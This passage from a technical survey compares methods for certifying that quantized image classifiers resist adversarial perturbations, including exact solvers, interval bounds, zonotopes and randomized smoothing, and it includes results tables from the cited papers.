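| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Robust |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Fooled |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | Robust |

The certificate fails at a step of 1/4, although it holds on both the coarser and the finer grid.

### Exact verification

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) constructed a toy network with the same property and then looked for it in a real classifier. Their verifier encodes the network's integer arithmetic bit by bit as a logical formula, and adds the conditions that the input lies within the budget and the output is wrong. A solver searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they are an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exist, the network is robust on that image.

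They trained an MNIST network with 890 neurons at full precision and rounded it afterward. The budget was 1 brightness level for 200 images and 2 levels for another 100. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, so the table gives percentages of the remaining 244, except in the last column. "Proof fails" means that the real-valued network is robust but the quantized one is not, and "attack fails" means the reverse.

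| Precision | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Proof fails | Attack fails | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 18 min |
| 7 bits | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 h 58 min |
| Full precision | 94.7 | 91.4 | – | – | – |

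A proof about the real-valued network does not hold for the 6-bit network on a quarter of the images. The 6-bit network probably misclassifies most of these images even without an attack, since clean accuracy falls by 21.3 points and robust accuracy by 21.7.

Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits. This is true of individual images, some of which are robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. In the table, four images that can fool the real-valued network are safe at 7 bits and only one is safe at 9, so at least three lose their robustness by 9 bits. Total robust accuracy, however, never falls as the number of bits rises.

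Exact verification also finds adversarial perturbations that attacks miss. At 7 bits, an iterated version of FGSM failed on 4 of the 33 images for which an adversarial perturbation existed, and at 10 bits it failed on none. Also at 10 bits, about 4 of 20 counterexamples that a verifier found for the real-valued network did not fool the quantized network, although other perturbations of the same images did. Even at this precision, a counterexample's failure to transfer therefore does not prove that the quantized network is robust on that image.

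The method does not scale far. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, Giacobbe and colleagues proved robustness on 99% of the tested images at 6 bits, but every attempt at 7 bits or more ran out of time.

### Intervals through rounded layers

Interval bound propagation is much faster because it follows only a lowest and a highest value for each activation. If input j has center m_j and can move by at most r_j in either direction, a linear unit with weights w_j and bias b has

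center = Σ w_j · m_j + b

radius = Σ |w_j| · r_j

Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the verifier can round both ends of the interval. On the 2-bit grid from 0 to 1, the interval from 0.44 to 0.52 becomes 1/3 to 2/3, and its width grows from 0.08 to 0.33. The interval from 0.40 to 0.48 shrinks to the single value 1/3. After the last layer, the image has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

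Interval bounds can be very loose because they ignore the relations between activations. For example, if two activations are always equal and both lie between 1/3 and 2/3, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −1/3 and 1/3. A failed interval proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) trains the network so that these loose bounds suffice to certify it. The loss adds up how far each wrong class's highest possible score exceeds the correct class's lowest possible score. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding. The perturbation budget rises gradually from 0 to 4 brightness levels during training.

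Their verifier then handles each image as follows:

1. Propagate the whole range of allowed inputs through the network. If the bounds prove robustness, stop.
2. Otherwise, run PGD inside that range. If it finds an adversarial example, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the range in two along its widest dimension and repeat for each half.

The procedure is complete because a quantized input has finitely many possible values, so the splitting must end. In practice it can take far too long, and Lechner and colleagues limited it to 20 seconds per image. The table compares their certified accuracy, in percent, with the results they list for two earlier solver-based verifiers.

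| Verifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 4 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1 | 92 | 0 | 85.6 | 44 | 0 |
| Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) | 97.1 | 99 | 53 | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| Lechner and colleagues | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The 99% in the second row exceeds that network's clean accuracy because it covers only a subset of the test images.

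Most of the improvement comes from the training. Splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4, and by even less elsewhere. That network's worst-case accuracy is therefore between 59.8%, the share of images certified, and 78.3%, the share if all the undecided images are also robust.

The method handles larger networks than the solvers do. The 8-bit MNIST network has five convolutional layers with about 3 million weights, plus two fully connected layers, while the 890-neuron network above has about 53,000 weights. But the budgets are small, since four brightness levels are about a nineteenth of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

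On CIFAR-10, the method gives either high accuracy or certificates, depending on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Lechner and colleagues obtained one network with 83.1% clean accuracy and no certificates, and another with 30.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 4. They attribute this to clipping. When an activation's interval covers the whole quantization range, a small change in the weights doesn't move either end, so the gradient is zero and training can't narrow the interval.

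### Bounds on the rounding error

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between activations that intervals lose. It represents each activation as a center plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so effects common to two activations cancel when the network subtracts one from the other. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends zonotopes to rounding and clipping. Where only rounding applies, the analysis keeps the original value and adds a new unknown of up to half a step.

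How much zonotopes improve on intervals depends on the precision. If two equal activations range from 0.44 to 0.52, then at 8 bits intervals allow their rounded values to differ by up to 21 steps, while zonotopes allow a difference of only 1. At 2 bits, both methods allow a difference of one step, so zonotopes give no tighter a bound.

Debbas and colleagues bound how much the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original network's. This bound alone does not prove robustness, but combined with a robustness certificate for the original network, it can prove that the quantized network is robust too. If the correct class leads by at least m in the original network for every allowed input, and rounding changes each logit by at most e, the correct class still leads by at least m − 2e in the quantized network.

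On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their tighter method gave error bounds about 70% to 85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, for the two smallest input ranges tested. QEBVerif gave tighter bounds on larger ranges.

Other recent work concerns the software that produces certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that attackers can exploit errors in earlier certifiers, and they wrote a certifier and proved its code correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) covers verifying deployed networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers floating-point arithmetic, which matters for a device that switches between FP32, FP16 and BF16. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*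 (2025) applies verification to flipped bits.

### Certificates from added randomness

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class the network predicts most often. A small perturbation shifts the noisy inputs only slightly, so it cannot change the prediction frequencies by much. This holds whatever the network computes, so the method doesn't need to analyze the network's layers.

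Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted this to chips that have only integer arithmetic. Their method, IntRS, draws noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution and adds it to the integer pixel values. The network itself stays at 8 bits throughout. To certify a CIFAR-10 image, IntRS picks the most frequent class in 100 noisy runs, counts how often that class appears in 100,000 more, and computes a lower confidence limit p for its probability. If p is above 1/2, the certified radius in the L2 norm is

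R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. Even if all 100,000 runs agree, it is only about 0.95. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 brightness levels allows perturbations with an L2 length of 1.7, so a certificate at this noise level can't cover it.

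The guarantee is also statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an image wrongly. But smoothing works with networks as large as ResNet-50. IntRS had about the same certified accuracy as full-precision smoothing, but took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor instead of 194.4.

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, build a random color palette from the image by picking pixels at random, adding noise to their colors, and choosing a few of the results. They then add noise to every pixel in the image and replace its color with the nearest one in the palette. An ordinary, unchanged classifier receives the new image.

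| Method | What is random | Network's precision |
|---|---|---|
| IntRS | Noise in the input pixels | Fixed at 8 bits |
| Randomized discretization | Noise in the pixels and the choice of palette | Fixed |
| Random Precision Switch | The bit-width of weights and activations | Drawn for each input |

Zhang and Liang's certificate depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of processed images changes under attack. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one. If an upper bound on the divergence is below half the square of the margin, a majority vote over enough runs almost certainly gives the correct class. The formal statement in their paper has the sign reversed, but Dong and Mao (2023) state it consistently in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*.

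The margin is at most 1, so U must be below 1/2. With noise alone, U = nε²/(2σ²) for an image with n values, which requires ε < σ/√n. For a 299 × 299 color image and Zhang and Liang's noise level of 32, the limit is 0.06 brightness levels. The palette lowers U to about a third, which raises the limit to about 0.11 and agrees with their finding that ImageNet certificates are useful only below 0.1. An 8-bit image cannot change by less than one level, so these certificates cover no actual change to a stored image. No proof therefore guarantees the 46.0% accuracy that Zhang and Liang report under PGD at a budget of 2.

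### What single-precision certificates imply for random precision

A certificate at one precision covers every perturbation within the budget, including perturbations designed to fool several precisions at once. If an image has certificates for the correct class at 10 of 13 equally likely bit-widths, the device classifies it correctly with probability at least 10/13, or 77%. The attacker may know the weights and the list of precisions. Averaged over the test images, this gives

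A_random ≥ Σ α_q · C_q

where α_q is the probability of precision q and C_q is the certified accuracy at that precision. Because robustness is not monotonic for individual images, certificates at 4 and 16 bits say nothing certain about the bit-widths between them, and each one needs its own proof.

The guarantee of 10/13 covers only a single attempt. A device that runs all 13 precisions and takes a majority vote is always right on this image, but it must make 13 predictions instead of one.

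Certificates at single precisions cannot prove that random precision beats the best fixed precision, because the average of the C_q is at most the largest of them. The exact results of Giacobbe and colleagues even rule out a gain in one case. If their device drew each of 6 to 10 bits with equal probability, its robust accuracy would be at least 85.6%, the average of the five robust accuracies. It would be at most 89.4%, the average accuracy without an attack, which is below the 91.4% that the 9-bit and 10-bit networks keep under the worst possible attack. The 6-bit network's low accuracy causes most of this loss, and random-precision training might have improved it.

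Proving a gain from random precision would require showing that, for some images, no single perturbation fools the network at all the precisions where separate perturbations can. Lechner and colleagues' splitting procedure could search for such proofs by discarding a range of inputs once the network is provably correct on it at enough precisions.

None of these methods certifies random-precision inference. IntRS and randomized discretization randomize the input, and the verifiers check one fixed precision at a time. The solver-based approach could in principle certify it, because its formula can contain several networks. Giacobbe and colleagues used this to compare a grade predictor's outputs for two students who differed only in gender. For random precision, the formula would contain the same network at each bit-width, but a single 10-bit copy with 890 neurons already took about nine hours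 per image to check.
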